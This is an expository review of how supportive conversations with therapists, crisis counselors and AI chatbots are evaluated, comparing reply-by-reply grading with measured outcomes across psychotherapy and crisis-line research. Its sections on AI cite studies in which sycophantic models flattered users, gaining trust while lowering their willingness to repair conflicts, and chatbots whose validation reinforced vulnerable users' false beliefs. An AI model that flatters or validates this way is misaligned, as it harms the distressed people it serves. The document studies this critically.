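# Measuring Supportive Conversations by Their Outcomes

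## What it means to judge a supportive conversation by its outcome

In a supportive conversation, a person in distress (the help-seeker) talks to a helper, such as a therapist, a crisis line volunteer or, increasingly, an AI system like ChatGPT. Crisis services and the companies that build these AI systems want to know whether their conversations help. The two basic ways to find out are to have raters grade each of the helper's messages against a standard of good support, and to have researchers check whether the help-seeker is better off after the conversation.

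Medicine faced the same choice earlier. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) separated the process of care, such as whether the physician took a proper history and ordered sensible tests, from its outcome, such as whether the patient recovered. Donabedian concluded that outcomes remain "the ultimate validators" of quality. But they are awkward to use because many things besides the care affect them, some take decades to appear, and a bad result does not show which step of the care went wrong.

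Tests of emotional support have mostly used process measures, which measure what happens inside the conversation. According to *EmoHarbor* (2026), a benchmark for AI supporters, most existing evaluations rely on measures of single utterances, such as fluency, empathy and informativeness. In these tests, raters grade each reply, meaning one message by the helper, given everything said before it. Raters often follow a rubric, a written list of criteria, and in recent work the rater is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores in place of a person. A reply's grade is a process measure, and so is a count of the helper's questions.

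A conversation's trajectory is its course turn by turn, including changes in the help-seeker's state. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* tracked negative language through crisis chats and found that it rose slightly near the start and then fell until the end. An outcome is a result for the help-seeker. Researchers measure immediate outcomes when the conversation ends and later outcomes days to months afterwards, occasionally years.

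### What counts as an outcome

The most direct method is to ask people how they feel. Earlier crisis line research had used judges to rate a caller's state, whereas *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016) relied on people who texted a crisis service to report whether they felt better. Self-reports can show large changes. In *Characteristics of Youth Crisis App Users*, a survey of people who had contacted the crisis app SafeUT, the average intensity of distress about a recent event fell from 4.19 before contact to 2.3 after. But distress can ease by itself, so a before-and-after difference may include improvement that would have happened without the contact.

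People often treat a conversation's helpfulness rating as a measure of its outcome, but the two are different. In the crisis counseling data behind *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020), only 26% of conversations had a survey response, and 89% of those responses rated the conversation as helpful. Even a complete set of ratings would not show whether anything changed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on people in a conflict with someone else. Participants trusted an AI model more and rated its quality higher when it flattered and agreed with them. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the experiment with a hypothetical chat and by 10% in the one with a live chat.

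Researchers can measure disengagement, when a texter stops answering before both sides have finished the conversation (closure), without a survey. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, detected it in transcripts from Crisis Text Line, a free American crisis service, by looking at the counselor's last message. If that message contained a phrase such as "haven't heard from you" or ended with an unanswered question, they counted the texter as disengaged. This method works for every recorded conversation, but it doesn't show why the texter stopped answering. The texter may have given up on the counselor, or a parent may have walked into the room. Closure also doesn't show that the conversation helped, because a texter who says a polite goodbye may feel no better.

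Symptom scales are standard questionnaires about problems such as depression, anxiety or loneliness, which researchers usually repeat over weeks or months. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of an AI well-being tool among students, the change in loneliness over time was very slightly better in the group with the tool (a standardized effect of 0.03). Researchers can use these scales to compare studies, but the scales miss outcomes their questions don't cover, such as a decision to leave a violent partner, and they cannot show which conversation made the difference.

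Outcomes also include what people do later. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies with later outcomes, at follow-ups from about a week to four years. Thirteen of them measured self-directed violence and seven measured use of other services. These results probably matter most to a crisis line. They also come longest after the conversation, which leaves time for other events to affect them, and most of the studies followed a single group without a comparison.

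### Two invented conversations

Suppose that two people contact a support service, each with distress of 8 out of 10. Both say that they cannot sleep because of exams. (The conversations and all their numbers are invented.)

In conversation A, the helper writes six warm replies. Each one acknowledges how exhausting exams are, and some suggest a way to wind down at night. A rater scores them 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4 out of 5, an average of 4.5. At the end, the person thanks the helper, but their distress is still 8.

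In conversation B, the helper also writes six replies, but in the third bluntly asks whether this is really about the exams. The rater finds the question abrupt and gives it a 2. The person then admits that they dropped out of the course in spring and told nobody. The remaining replies deal with how to tell the family. The scores are 5, 4, 2, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 3.8, and the person's distress ends at 5.

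Grading the replies ranks A above B, but judging by the outcome reverses the order. Something close to B has happened in real therapy. *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* (Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko, 1998) retells a published case in which a therapist sharply told an adolescent client to get his dirty shoes off the couch. Few rubrics would give the remark a high mark, but it ended a stalemate, supposedly because the boy's father had never set him limits.

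Still, a pair of conversations cannot show which helper is better. The person in B may have been ready to talk and might have calmed down with anybody. This problem is called confounding. A third factor, such as how distressed or open the person was at the start, affects both the helper's behavior and the outcome. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives the example of a congenial client. Counselors may use more positive language with such a client, who is also easier to satisfy, so positive language will appear to work even if it does nothing.

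### When reply scores and outcomes agree

Reply grading assigns each reply a score *g*(*h*, *a*), where *h* is the history, everything said so far, and *a* is the helper's next reply. It then averages the scores. Outcome evaluation estimates E[*Y*], the expected value of the outcome *Y* when this helper holds the conversation. For the invented pair, *Y* is the fall in distress, which is 0 in A and 3 in B.

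To connect the two, take some typical helper as a reference. At any point in a conversation there is an outcome to expect if the reference helper carries on from there. Now let another helper write just the next reply, and hand the conversation back. The expected outcome moves up or down by some amount, *D*(*h*, *a*), which is the change that this one reply causes. A theorem from reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, ties these changes to the final result. In the notation used here, the version in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) comes to this:

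E[*Y* with the new helper] − E[*Y* with the reference helper] = the expected sum of *D*(*h*, *a*) over all the new helper's replies

Suppose the reference helper would reduce distress by 1 point on average, and A and B are typical of their helpers. B's helper reduces it by 3 points, so the changes must add up to +2, and the blunt question could account for all of that. A's helper doesn't reduce it at all, so the changes for those six replies must add up to −1. The replies were each graded 4 or 5, but they lose an average of a sixth of a point each because the reference helper would sometimes have used that turn to ask what was wrong.

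Average reply scores therefore rank helpers correctly if *g* is *D* on another scale and the conversations are about equally long. Ranking the replies correctly at each moment is not enough, because one reply that gains 2 points can outweigh five that each lose a tenth of a point. The replies must also be scored on histories that arise when the new helper is talking, since those are the histories in the sum. A test that supplies a ready-made history and asks for the next reply uses somebody else's conversation, so the helper never has to deal with the effects of its own earlier replies.

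AI researchers have found the same gap in other kinds of conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, note that high rewards for individual responses need not add up to a high reward for the whole conversation. They therefore scored each response by the final result expected to follow it, which they estimated by continuing the conversation with a simulated user, a language model playing the person. In document editing, models trained on this score produced better texts in fewer words than models trained on immediate rewards. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports a similar result from simulated five-turn chats, where optimizing each response separately could make the overall conversation worse. These experiments show that the gap exists, but neither measured distress, so they don't show how large it is in emotional support.

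### Timing, repetition and omission

Timing is one reason why *g* and *D* diverge. Stiles and colleagues cite researchers who expected therapists' smiles and nods to go with better results but found no such link. The researchers suspected that when a therapist nodded mattered more than how often. A rubric item such as "asks an open question" earns the same credit in the second message as in the twentieth, although the question may open up the problem in one and interrupt a goodbye in the other. Averaging makes this worse because it gives every reply equal weight. Nguyen and colleagues built their method on the idea that the expected outcome depends heavily on what the counselor says next at some moments and hardly at all at others.

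Grading replies one at a time misses the harm done by repetition across a conversation. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that six language models followed a fixed pattern, with paraphrase and validation near the start. That can be fine in a single reply. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that models repeated a tactic, such as advice or validation, in the next reply with a probability of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for human supporters. More repetition was associated with less willingness to return (a correlation of −0.287). The dialogues came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so current models may do better, and willingness to return is a weak proxy for benefit. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models as supporters, also found that people vary their strategies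 more. It attributes the models' sometimes higher empathy ratings partly to an even, polite tone without human bluntness, which is roughly the contrast between A and B.

Repeated supportive replies can also do harm. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots in conversations with simulated users who had psychiatric vulnerabilities. The chatbots' concerning behavior increased as the conversations went on. The risk was highest where replies that would ordinarily be supportive reinforced the user's problem, as when validation strengthens a false belief.

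Omissions are even harder to grade because there is no reply to score. In the experiments on flattery, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. Each answer could seem caring even though the conversation lacked the one thing that might have led to an apology. Many tests are designed in a way that hides omissions. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes evaluations that present the whole situation in a single prompt. Such evaluations don't penalize a helper that never asks questions. The researchers instead cut Reddit posts into fragments and revealed them turn by turn.

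A partial remedy is to grade replies by the reaction they get. *TEA-Bench* (2026) tells its judge to give lower scores when a reply looks appropriate in isolation but the help-seeker ignores or rejects it. This would probably miss conversation A, because its help-seeker accepted every reply with thanks.

### The case for grading single replies

Grading replies is inexpensive because raters can score a thousand of them without contacting any help-seekers, and developers can rerun the same test on every new model. Grading also shows where a fault lies, which a distress score at the end of a conversation cannot.

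Judging care by the treatments given can take far less data than judging it by outcomes. *Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) calculates how many patients an auditor would need to tell two hypothetical hospitals apart by their treatment of heart attacks. One hospital uses none of the proven treatments, and 30% of its patients die. The other uses them 31% as often as it could, and 25% die. The auditor would need 1,350 patients per hospital to detect the difference from deaths, but only 27 to detect it from the treatments given.

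Scores for individual replies may also capture much of the information in a whole conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that a conversation's average turn-by-turn risk score correlated at 0.87 with a separate score for the whole conversation. But LLM judges gave both scores based on the chatbot's conduct, so the correlation is little evidence of how a help-seeker would have fared.

Ratings may be less repeatable than they seem. The usual check is kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Raters who agree on 80% of replies when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6. In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, clinicians had a kappa of 0.64 when they applied a rubric to the final turn of a conversation. When they labeled every turn of the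 same conversations, kappa was about 0.03, close to chance, and the researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis.

The case for reading the reply itself is strongest when the reply is dangerous. A helper who tells a suicidal person how to obtain a lethal dose has failed whatever follows, even if the person ends the chat calmer. One such reply would barely change an average over ten thousand conversations, so somebody has to read it.

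Mant and Hicks could count treatments instead of deaths because randomized trials had already shown that those treatments save lives. They call process monitoring inappropriate without such evidence. For ordinary replies, a grade for warmth can therefore stand in for an outcome only if a comparable test has shown that warmth improves that outcome.

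## Psychotherapy research on what happens in sessions and who improves

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have looked for evidence that particular things therapists do in sessions help clients improve. Most of this work, called process research, follows the same steps. Researchers record sessions, and coders either sort every statement into a category, such as "question" or "advice", or rate a whole session for a quality such as empathy. Clients fill in symptom questionnaires before and after treatment, and the researchers calculate whether clients whose sessions contained more of the behavior or quality improved more.

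The usual result is a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that is associated with variation in the process measure. A correlation of 0.3 gives 9%, and the other 91% comes from other differences between clients, including errors in the questionnaires. A correlation also doesn't show whether the process influences the outcome or the outcome influences the process, and it may arise because a third factor influences both.

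### Alliance and empathy

The most researched process measure is the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers usually measure it by asking clients how much they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other".

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 independent samples totaling about 30,000 clients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), so the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If half of all clients improved and half had a strong alliance, this correlation would mean that 64% of those with a strong alliance improved, compared with 36% of the others. In 23 samples of therapy by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was almost the same (0.275). It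 was weaker for substance use (0.14) than for depression (0.26), possibly because many of the substance use studies counted dropout as the outcome, and people drop out for many reasons.

Results varied considerably across samples, and about 71% of that variability reflected real differences rather than chance. The studies used 39 different alliance questionnaires, and even the four best-established ones share less than half their variance, so "the alliance" refers to a family of related measures.

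Results for empathy are similar. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) describes empathy as understanding what another person is experiencing or trying to express. Their earlier meta-analysis (2011), of 59 samples with 3,599 clients, found a correlation of 0.31 between empathy and outcome, which accounts for a little under 10% of the variation in outcome. This share can't be added to the alliance's 8%, because the two measures overlap. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that clients who perceive more empathy also tend to report a better alliance.

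Empathy as a quality of the whole relationship predicts improvement, but the number of empathic reflections a therapist makes may not. In an empathic reflection, the therapist restates what the client seems to mean or feel, which is probably what most people would look for in an empathic reply. Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between such reflections and how well therapy went. They concluded that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client are what matter. A rater who gives a point for each reflection may therefore be scoring something that doesn't predict improvement.

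### Whether a good alliance makes people better

Clients who are already improving may think better of their therapist, and the timing of the measurements gives this explanation some support. The alliance's correlation with outcome was 0.30 when researchers measured the alliance near the end of treatment, but 0.22 when they measured it in the first five sessions. An early alliance therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) gives the same figure.

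Flückiger and colleagues also examined 66 studies that reported the correlation with and without adjustment for factors such as the severity of symptoms at intake. Adjustment lowered it only from 0.25 to 0.22, and the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that the alliance merely reflects how ill people were when they arrived, although researchers could not adjust for factors they had not measured.

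*Psychotherapy Works*, a review of the field, reports that therapists whose alliances are better on average also have somewhat better results. Confounding is less of a worry in comparisons between therapists because differences between clients should partly even out over a caseload, as long as easy clients don't all go to the same therapists.

An experiment would settle whether the alliance causes improvement, but Flückiger and colleagues consider a direct one impossible because assigning clients to a bad alliance would be unethical. They call the alliance a moderate facilitating cause of improvement, while accepting that no experiment has shown this. Their conclusion seems about right, though the causal claim depends heavily on the adjustments.

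Even if the alliance does help, it is hard to use for grading replies because it develops from what both people do over time. Flückiger and colleagues point out that a coder can identify an exchange that strengthens or disrupts the alliance but cannot label any particular response as "the alliance".

### Change talk, link by link

Motivational interviewing offers a more specific theory of how a helper's statements lead to an outcome. In this style of counseling, often used to treat drinking and drug use, the helper tries to get clients to voice their own reasons for changing. The idea is that people are more easily persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

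To test the theory, coders classify what the helper and the client say. They label the helper's statements as consistent with the method if, for example, the helper affirms the client or stresses that the choice is the client's own. Advising, confronting and directing count as inconsistent. Client statements that favor change are called change talk ("I'd like to wake up without a hangover"), those that favor staying the same are called sustain talk ("Drinking is the only thing that calms me down"), and the rest are neutral. The theory predicts that consistent statements lead to change talk, which leads to changed behavior.

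Counting alone is a weak test of the link between the helper's statements and change talk. Suppose two sessions each contain ten reflections by the helper and ten change statements by the client. In one, every change statement directly follows a reflection. In the other, the client makes all ten before the helper's first reflection. The counts are identical, but the reflections could have prompted the change talk only in the first session.

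Sequence analysis uses the order of statements in a session. For each kind of helper statement, researchers calculate how often the client's next statement is change talk, and compare that with the rate they would expect if the client's speech didn't depend on what the helper had just said. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* did this for 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. After a question about not taking medication, 58% of patients' statements were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. After a question that raised both sides, 19% were sustain talk and 36% were change talk. Surprisingly, patients gave a neutral answer to nine out of ten statements that affirmed them or emphasized their control.

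*The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (2026) found the same pattern in treatment for substance use. Questions and reflections about change were the main statements that drew out change talk. Clients produced change talk 44 times after other statements consistent with the method, compared with 43 expected by chance. But in an older study of 97 brief interventions in an emergency department, only behaviors consistent with the method made change talk more likely, according to the review *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*. The results may differ because of what each study counted as consistent, since the two other studies coded questions and reflections about change separately.

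These sequences partly reflect ordinary conversation, because most people who are asked about their reasons for change will answer with change talk. So it matters more whether change talk that a helper draws out this way predicts what clients later do.

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca, Borsari and colleagues, 2018) tested each link and covers 36 primary studies with 3,025 participants. The table gives its results as summarized in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*.

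| Link | Result |
|---|---|
| More consistent statements and more change talk | Large positive relationship |
| More consistent statements and more sustain talk | Medium to large positive relationship, contrary to the theory |
| Higher proportion of consistent statements and higher proportion of change talk | Small positive relationship |
| More inconsistent statements and client talk | More sustain talk, no relationship with change talk |
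| More change talk and behavior afterwards | No evidence of a relationship |
| More sustain talk and behavior afterwards | Small relationship with worse outcomes |
| Higher proportion of change talk and behavior afterwards | Positive relationship with behavior change |

The meta-analysis found no support for the other part of the theory, which holds that the helper's empathy and general attitude also contribute.

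The results for counts probably partly reflect the length of conversations, since a long session contains more of everything, including helpful statements, change talk and sustain talk. Proportions remove this effect, and with proportions both links between the helper's skill and the outcome hold. But the connection through both links is weaker than either link alone. If each link were a correlation of 0.2 and nothing else connected skill to outcome, their correlation would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

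Adding up all change talk may also hide which statements predict outcomes. Magill, Bernstein, Hoadley and colleagues (2019) concluded from a preliminary meta-analysis, *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, that subtypes of change and sustain talk differ in how well they predict outcomes. The review of brief alcohol interventions describes a study of 54 recorded conversations with homeless adolescents. The adolescents said that they didn't want to change, or couldn't, only about once every eight minutes. Yet these statements strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later, while statements of commitment did not predict outcomes.

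### Coding sessions by machine

Human coding is slow, so most of these studies are small. Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, trained a model to do most of the coding. They studied cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that works on thoughts and habits, which therapists delivered through typed messages. A psychologist labeled the therapists' messages in 290 transcripts, and the model learned to apply the labels. It then coded 90,934 session transcripts from 17,572 patients, using 24 categories.

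Patients answered depression and anxiety questionnaires before every session, and 63.4% improved by more than measurement error would explain. The researchers reported an odds ratio for each category. The odds of improving are the chance of improving divided by the chance of not improving, and the ratio gives the factor by which the odds rise with more of that content. These were the categories that went with improvement:

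| What the therapist did more of | Odds ratio for improvement |
|---|---|
| Praise the patient | 1.21 |
| Plan for the future | 1.12 |
| Discuss the patient's perceptions of change | 1.11 |
| Use methods for changing thoughts and behavior | 1.11 |
| Set an agenda | 1.08 |
| Ask for feedback | 1.06 |
| Give feedback | 1.05 |
| Review homework | 1.04 |

Talk unrelated to therapy was associated with less improvement. All these associations are modest. For a patient with the average 63.4% chance of improving, an odds ratio of 1.21 corresponds to a chance of about 68%, and one of 1.04 to about 64%.

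Praise heads the list, but this doesn't mean that therapists should praise more. Patients who are getting better do their homework and report successes, which gives therapists something to praise. The same objection applies to planning the future and discussing change. It applies less to setting an agenda, which a therapist can do however the patient is doing. Ewbank and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure whether a therapist used a technique appropriately, that they had no long-term outcomes, and that they left out patient factors that probably matter.

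In a later paper, *Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes in internet-enabled cognitive behavioural therapy* (2021), the same group used a model trained on 340 transcripts to classify the statements of about 34,000 patients. Talk that moved toward change was associated with higher odds of improvement, and talk that moved away from it with lower odds. The result is similar to the one for motivational interviewing, but it comes from a different treatment and a far larger sample. It could still mean that patients who are going to improve talk differently from the start.

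The content of counseling conversations seems to predict clients' satisfaction far better than it predicts change in their symptoms. In *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to code text-based counseling and measured how well all the content together predicted each outcome. The multiple correlations were 0.46 for satisfaction, 0.43 for engagement and 0.13 for change in depression. This means the content explained about 21% of the variation in satisfaction but less than 2% of the variation in symptom change. Someone who judged counselors by this content would mostly be judging how satisfied and engaged their clients were.

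Language models have since made it possible to rate whole sessions as well. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (2026) applied them to 1,573 sessions. Its introduction still describes the effects of specific therapist behaviors on patients as poorly characterized in many cases. More data makes the estimates more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises because therapists choose what to do based on how the client is doing.

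### How a helpful ingredient can show no correlation

Stiles and colleagues center their argument on that choice. They use the term responsiveness for behavior that changes as the situation develops. A therapist picks a treatment to suit the problem, changes tactics when a session goes badly, and rephrases a sentence halfway through because the client frowns. They argue that process research often treats therapy like a fixed dose of a drug. This could explain why studies had found no consistent link between outcomes and things that therapists consider obviously important, such as interpretations and self-disclosure.

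In an invented example of the problem, four clients need one, two, three and four doses, respectively, of an ingredient such as reassurance. Each client improves by 6 points if they get all the doses they need, and by 2 points less for every missing dose.

| Client | Doses needed | Doses when therapist meets every need | Improvement | Doses when therapist falls short with client 4 | Improvement |
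|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

When the therapist meets every need, all four clients improve equally, whether they got one dose or four, so a researcher would find no relationship between dose and improvement. The covariance is zero, and the correlation is undefined because the outcomes are identical. With many clients and some random variation, the correlation would be close to zero. Yet the ingredient matters a great deal. Without it, client 1 would have improved by 4 points and client 2 by 2, client 3 would have stayed the same, and client 4 would have got worse by 2.

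When the therapist gives client 4 one dose too few, the correlation between dose and improvement becomes −0.52, so the ingredient looks harmful even though every dose helped. *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) gives a realistic example. Clients with little insight may need a therapist to repeat an interpretation several times, and may still end up worse off than insightful clients who needed it once. Interpretations would then correlate with poor outcomes even if they work. Counselors on text lines also adapt to the person's situation, so raw counts of their behavior are misleading in the same way.

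Critics thought the problem was technical. In a 1994 exchange, George Silberschatz proposed more complex measures and Lee Sechrest proposed more complex analyses. The reply, *Drugs, Recipes, Babies, Bathwater, and Psychotherapy Process Outcome Relations* (1994), reports that an analysis of the kind Sechrest proposed did no better, and argues that the problem is how researchers interpret the correlations. In the example, a better measure of dose would change nothing, because the doses are already exact. The critics still had a point about measurement, because data on what each client needed would solve the problem, but nobody has a questionnaire for how much reassurance a person needs.

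Kramer and Stiles extend the argument to randomized trials. Therapists in every treatment group watch for signs of trouble and adjust, which tends to even out the results of competing treatments. These adjustments make it hard to say what a treatment consisted of, but a trial can still show whether people do better when they receive it, adjustments included.

The argument can also be used too freely, because if responsiveness could explain every missing correlation, no null result would count against a technique. Kramer and Stiles reviewed 178 publications that cited the original paper and judged that 120 only acknowledged the problem, for instance to explain away an unexpected finding, without proposing a way to deal with it.

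### Studying helpers who adapt

Researchers can remove some of the confounding by comparing each client with themselves. They test whether a client has fewer symptoms after a session in which the alliance was better than usual for that client. This removes the effect of stable differences between clients, such as friendliness or insight. Flückiger and colleagues list several such studies in which changes in the alliance preceded changes in symptoms. But circumstances that vary from week to week can still confound the results. A promotion at work could improve both the alliance in one session and the symptoms a week later. And if a therapist works hardest in a client's worst weeks, hard work will still look harmful.

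Another approach is to rate whether the therapist did the right thing, rather than measure how much the therapist did. In the table's second case, subtracting the doses needed from the doses received gives 0, 0, 0 and −1, and these scores correlate perfectly with improvement. Kramer and Stiles suggest that alliance and empathy predict outcomes better than techniques do because ratings of them already include a judgment of appropriateness. The near-zero result for empathic reflections fits this explanation well. But the rater has to know what the client needed. A rater who sees the client brighten may decide that the previous remark was right, and then the rating partly measures the outcome it is meant to predict. Another helper also can't learn what to do from a high rating for appropriateness.

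Sequences are more useful for that purpose because they connect an action to what came before and after it. Stiles and colleagues describe single-case studies in which the client showed a frightening belief in the session, for example about what would happen if they were honest. When the therapist responded in a way that contradicted the belief, the client became more engaged over the next few moments. This approach takes the client's need into account, but engagement a minute later is still a process measure.

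Ruptures, or strains and breakdowns in the alliance, show why the order of events matters. Stiles and colleagues reproduce part of a session with Rhoda, a student with anorexia whose mother had left her to run the household. The therapist suggested that the mother was overreacting to Rhoda's claims of independence, much as Rhoda had overreacted when her family told her to eat less and she stopped eating. Rhoda was silent, then changed the subject from food. After some fumbling, the therapist dropped the comparison and agreed that nobody could expect a student to run a whole house. Linguists who analyzed the session read this as a repair. A grader who saw only the last reply would find it kind and sensible but wouldn't know that it was repairing a rupture.

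There is little evidence on whether ruptures affect outcomes. The meta-analysis *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (2026) found only four studies that met its criteria, with 301 clients in total, about 1% of the number in the alliance meta-analysis. The treatments lasted 15 to 36 weekly sessions, which gave therapists far more time to repair ruptures than a single chat allows.

### Measuring clients at every session

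Therapists can also respond to a client's measured progress instead of relying on their own impressions. In routine outcome monitoring, clients fill in a short questionnaire throughout treatment, often at every session. Software compares their scores with the progress it predicts from earlier clients' data and warns the therapist when a client is doing worse than predicted. The therapist might then ask about the alliance, look into problems outside therapy or offer more sessions.

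Therapy fails often enough to justify studying what happens in sessions and who improves. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites figures from more than 6,000 patients in ordinary services, of whom 56% showed no reliable change and another 8% got worse.

Researchers can also test monitoring in experiments by randomly choosing which therapists or clients get the feedback, whereas they cannot assign clients to a poor alliance. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* describes an early meta-analysis of three studies that found an average difference between groups of 0.39 standard deviations. Another early meta-analysis, of five studies, found that feedback cut the share of patients who deteriorated from 20% to 12%. A later analysis of twelve studies found an average effect of only 0.10 and no lasting benefit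 at follow-up.

More than 40 randomized trials have now tested feedback. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* gives an effect size of 0.14 to 0.15 from the latest and most comprehensive meta-analyses. At 0.15, a randomly chosen client with feedback would do better than a randomly chosen client without it about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. However, *Comparing counselling alone versus counselling supplemented with guided use*, the protocol for a trial with university students, cites a meta-analysis of 17 trials that found no significant difference in symptoms and found the trials' methods weak.

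We would expect a small average benefit if most clients are doing fine and their therapists learn nothing new from the scores. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* reports that feedback helps more when a client is off track, and that the risk of a bad outcome falls further when therapists then attend to likely causes, such as a weak alliance or a loss of social support. The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on clients whose scores trigger a warning and whose therapists have another session in which to act on it. Helpers on a crisis line may have no later conversation with the person in which to do so.

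## Crisis line studies that use trained raters and user surveys

Crisis line counselors usually talk with a person once and never learn what happened next, so researchers can't repeat a questionnaire session after session. They have mostly relied on trained raters, who listen to calls or read transcripts and judge whether the person improved, or on surveys of the people who used the service.

### Observers who listened to calls

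Mishara and colleagues (2007) had observers listen silently to 2,611 calls to 14 helplines in the American 1-800-SUICIDE network. The observers recorded what the helper did and how the caller changed during the call, and the researchers compared the two in 1,431 crisis calls. A better outcome meant that the caller seemed to improve before hanging up.

Empathy and respect were associated with better outcomes, as were two groups of related behaviors that the researchers called "supportive approach and good contact" and "collaborative problem solving". Active listening was not associated with better outcomes. Similarly, psychotherapy research has found that a therapist's empathy predicts improvement but the number of empathic reflections doesn't.

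In the earlier *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle studied 617 calls to two suicide prevention centers and sorted the responses of 110 volunteers into 20 categories. The success rate depended on the measure. Depressive mood decreased in 14% of calls and suicidal urgency in 27%, while helper and caller reached a "contract", or agreement, in 68%. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, treat this study as evidence for active listening and the 2007 study as evidence for problem-solving.

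An observer who has just heard a warm, skilled helper may also hear more relief in the caller's voice, which would link good helping to good outcomes even if callers felt no different. According to *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a Dutch study, the vast majority of helpline studies have relied only on observers' ratings, many of them unvalidated. But observers don't always see improvement. The Dutch study cites work by Mishara and colleagues in which suicidal urgency decreased in 16% of users, stayed the same in 76% and seemed to get worse in 8%.

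### How the helping style changes during a chat

Cox and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they gave each conversation a single style score, even though listening might help early on and problem-solving later. They examined 269 online chats between suicidal adults and a crisis center in British Columbia.

Coders sorted everything the counselors wrote into 21 behaviors, such as restating, reflecting a feeling, asking a closed question or giving direct guidance. Each behavior counted as either active listening or collaborative problem-solving, so every turn received a percentage for each style. The coders agreed closely on which style the counselors were using (a kappa of 0.91).

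Two research assistants also judged the outcome of each chat. They marked a chat resolved if, for example, the client's distress or suicidal thinking clearly decreased. They marked it unresolved if these clearly didn't decrease, or if the client turned down a referral, called the chat unhelpful or left despite the counselor's protests. This gave 202 resolved and 67 unresolved chats.

Active listening made up 63% of counselors' behavior in resolved chats and 67% in unresolved ones, a small difference. But 94% of the variation in counselors' style was within chats rather than between them, and a single score for a whole chat cannot measure that variation.

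The researchers then fitted a curve to each group. In resolved chats, active listening started at about 88%, fell quickly, leveled off somewhat in the middle and then fell again, to 9% at the end. In unresolved chats, it started at about 84%, fell more slowly to a low of 40% around turn 60 and then rose to 46%. The starting points did not differ significantly, so the styles diverged during the conversation.

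Cox and colleagues suggest that counselors in the unresolved chats may have moved to problem-solving before they had built a relationship, then tried to repair the relationship by listening more. But the average unresolved chat had only 30 turns, so probably very few lasted long enough to show the return to listening. In the published curves, active listening at turn 30 is roughly 46% in resolved chats and 51% in unresolved ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for a slower move toward problem-solving in unresolved chats than for a return to listening.

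The client may also have caused the pattern. A person who rejects every suggestion leaves the counselor little to do except listen, and will probably still be distressed at the end. The definition of the outcome adds to the problem, because a chat counted as unresolved if the client turned down a referral, and discussing a referral is itself a form of problem-solving. The study also excluded chats that were shorter than 30 minutes or had unclear outcomes, so it provides little evidence about people who calm down or give up quickly.

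### What texters report

Crisis Text Line sends texters an optional survey when the conversation ends. *Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) analyzed a year of these surveys, from October 2017 to October 2018. Of 380,850 eligible texters, 85,877 (22.5%) answered at least the first question, which asked whether the conversation was helpful. Of those who answered, 86.5% said yes.

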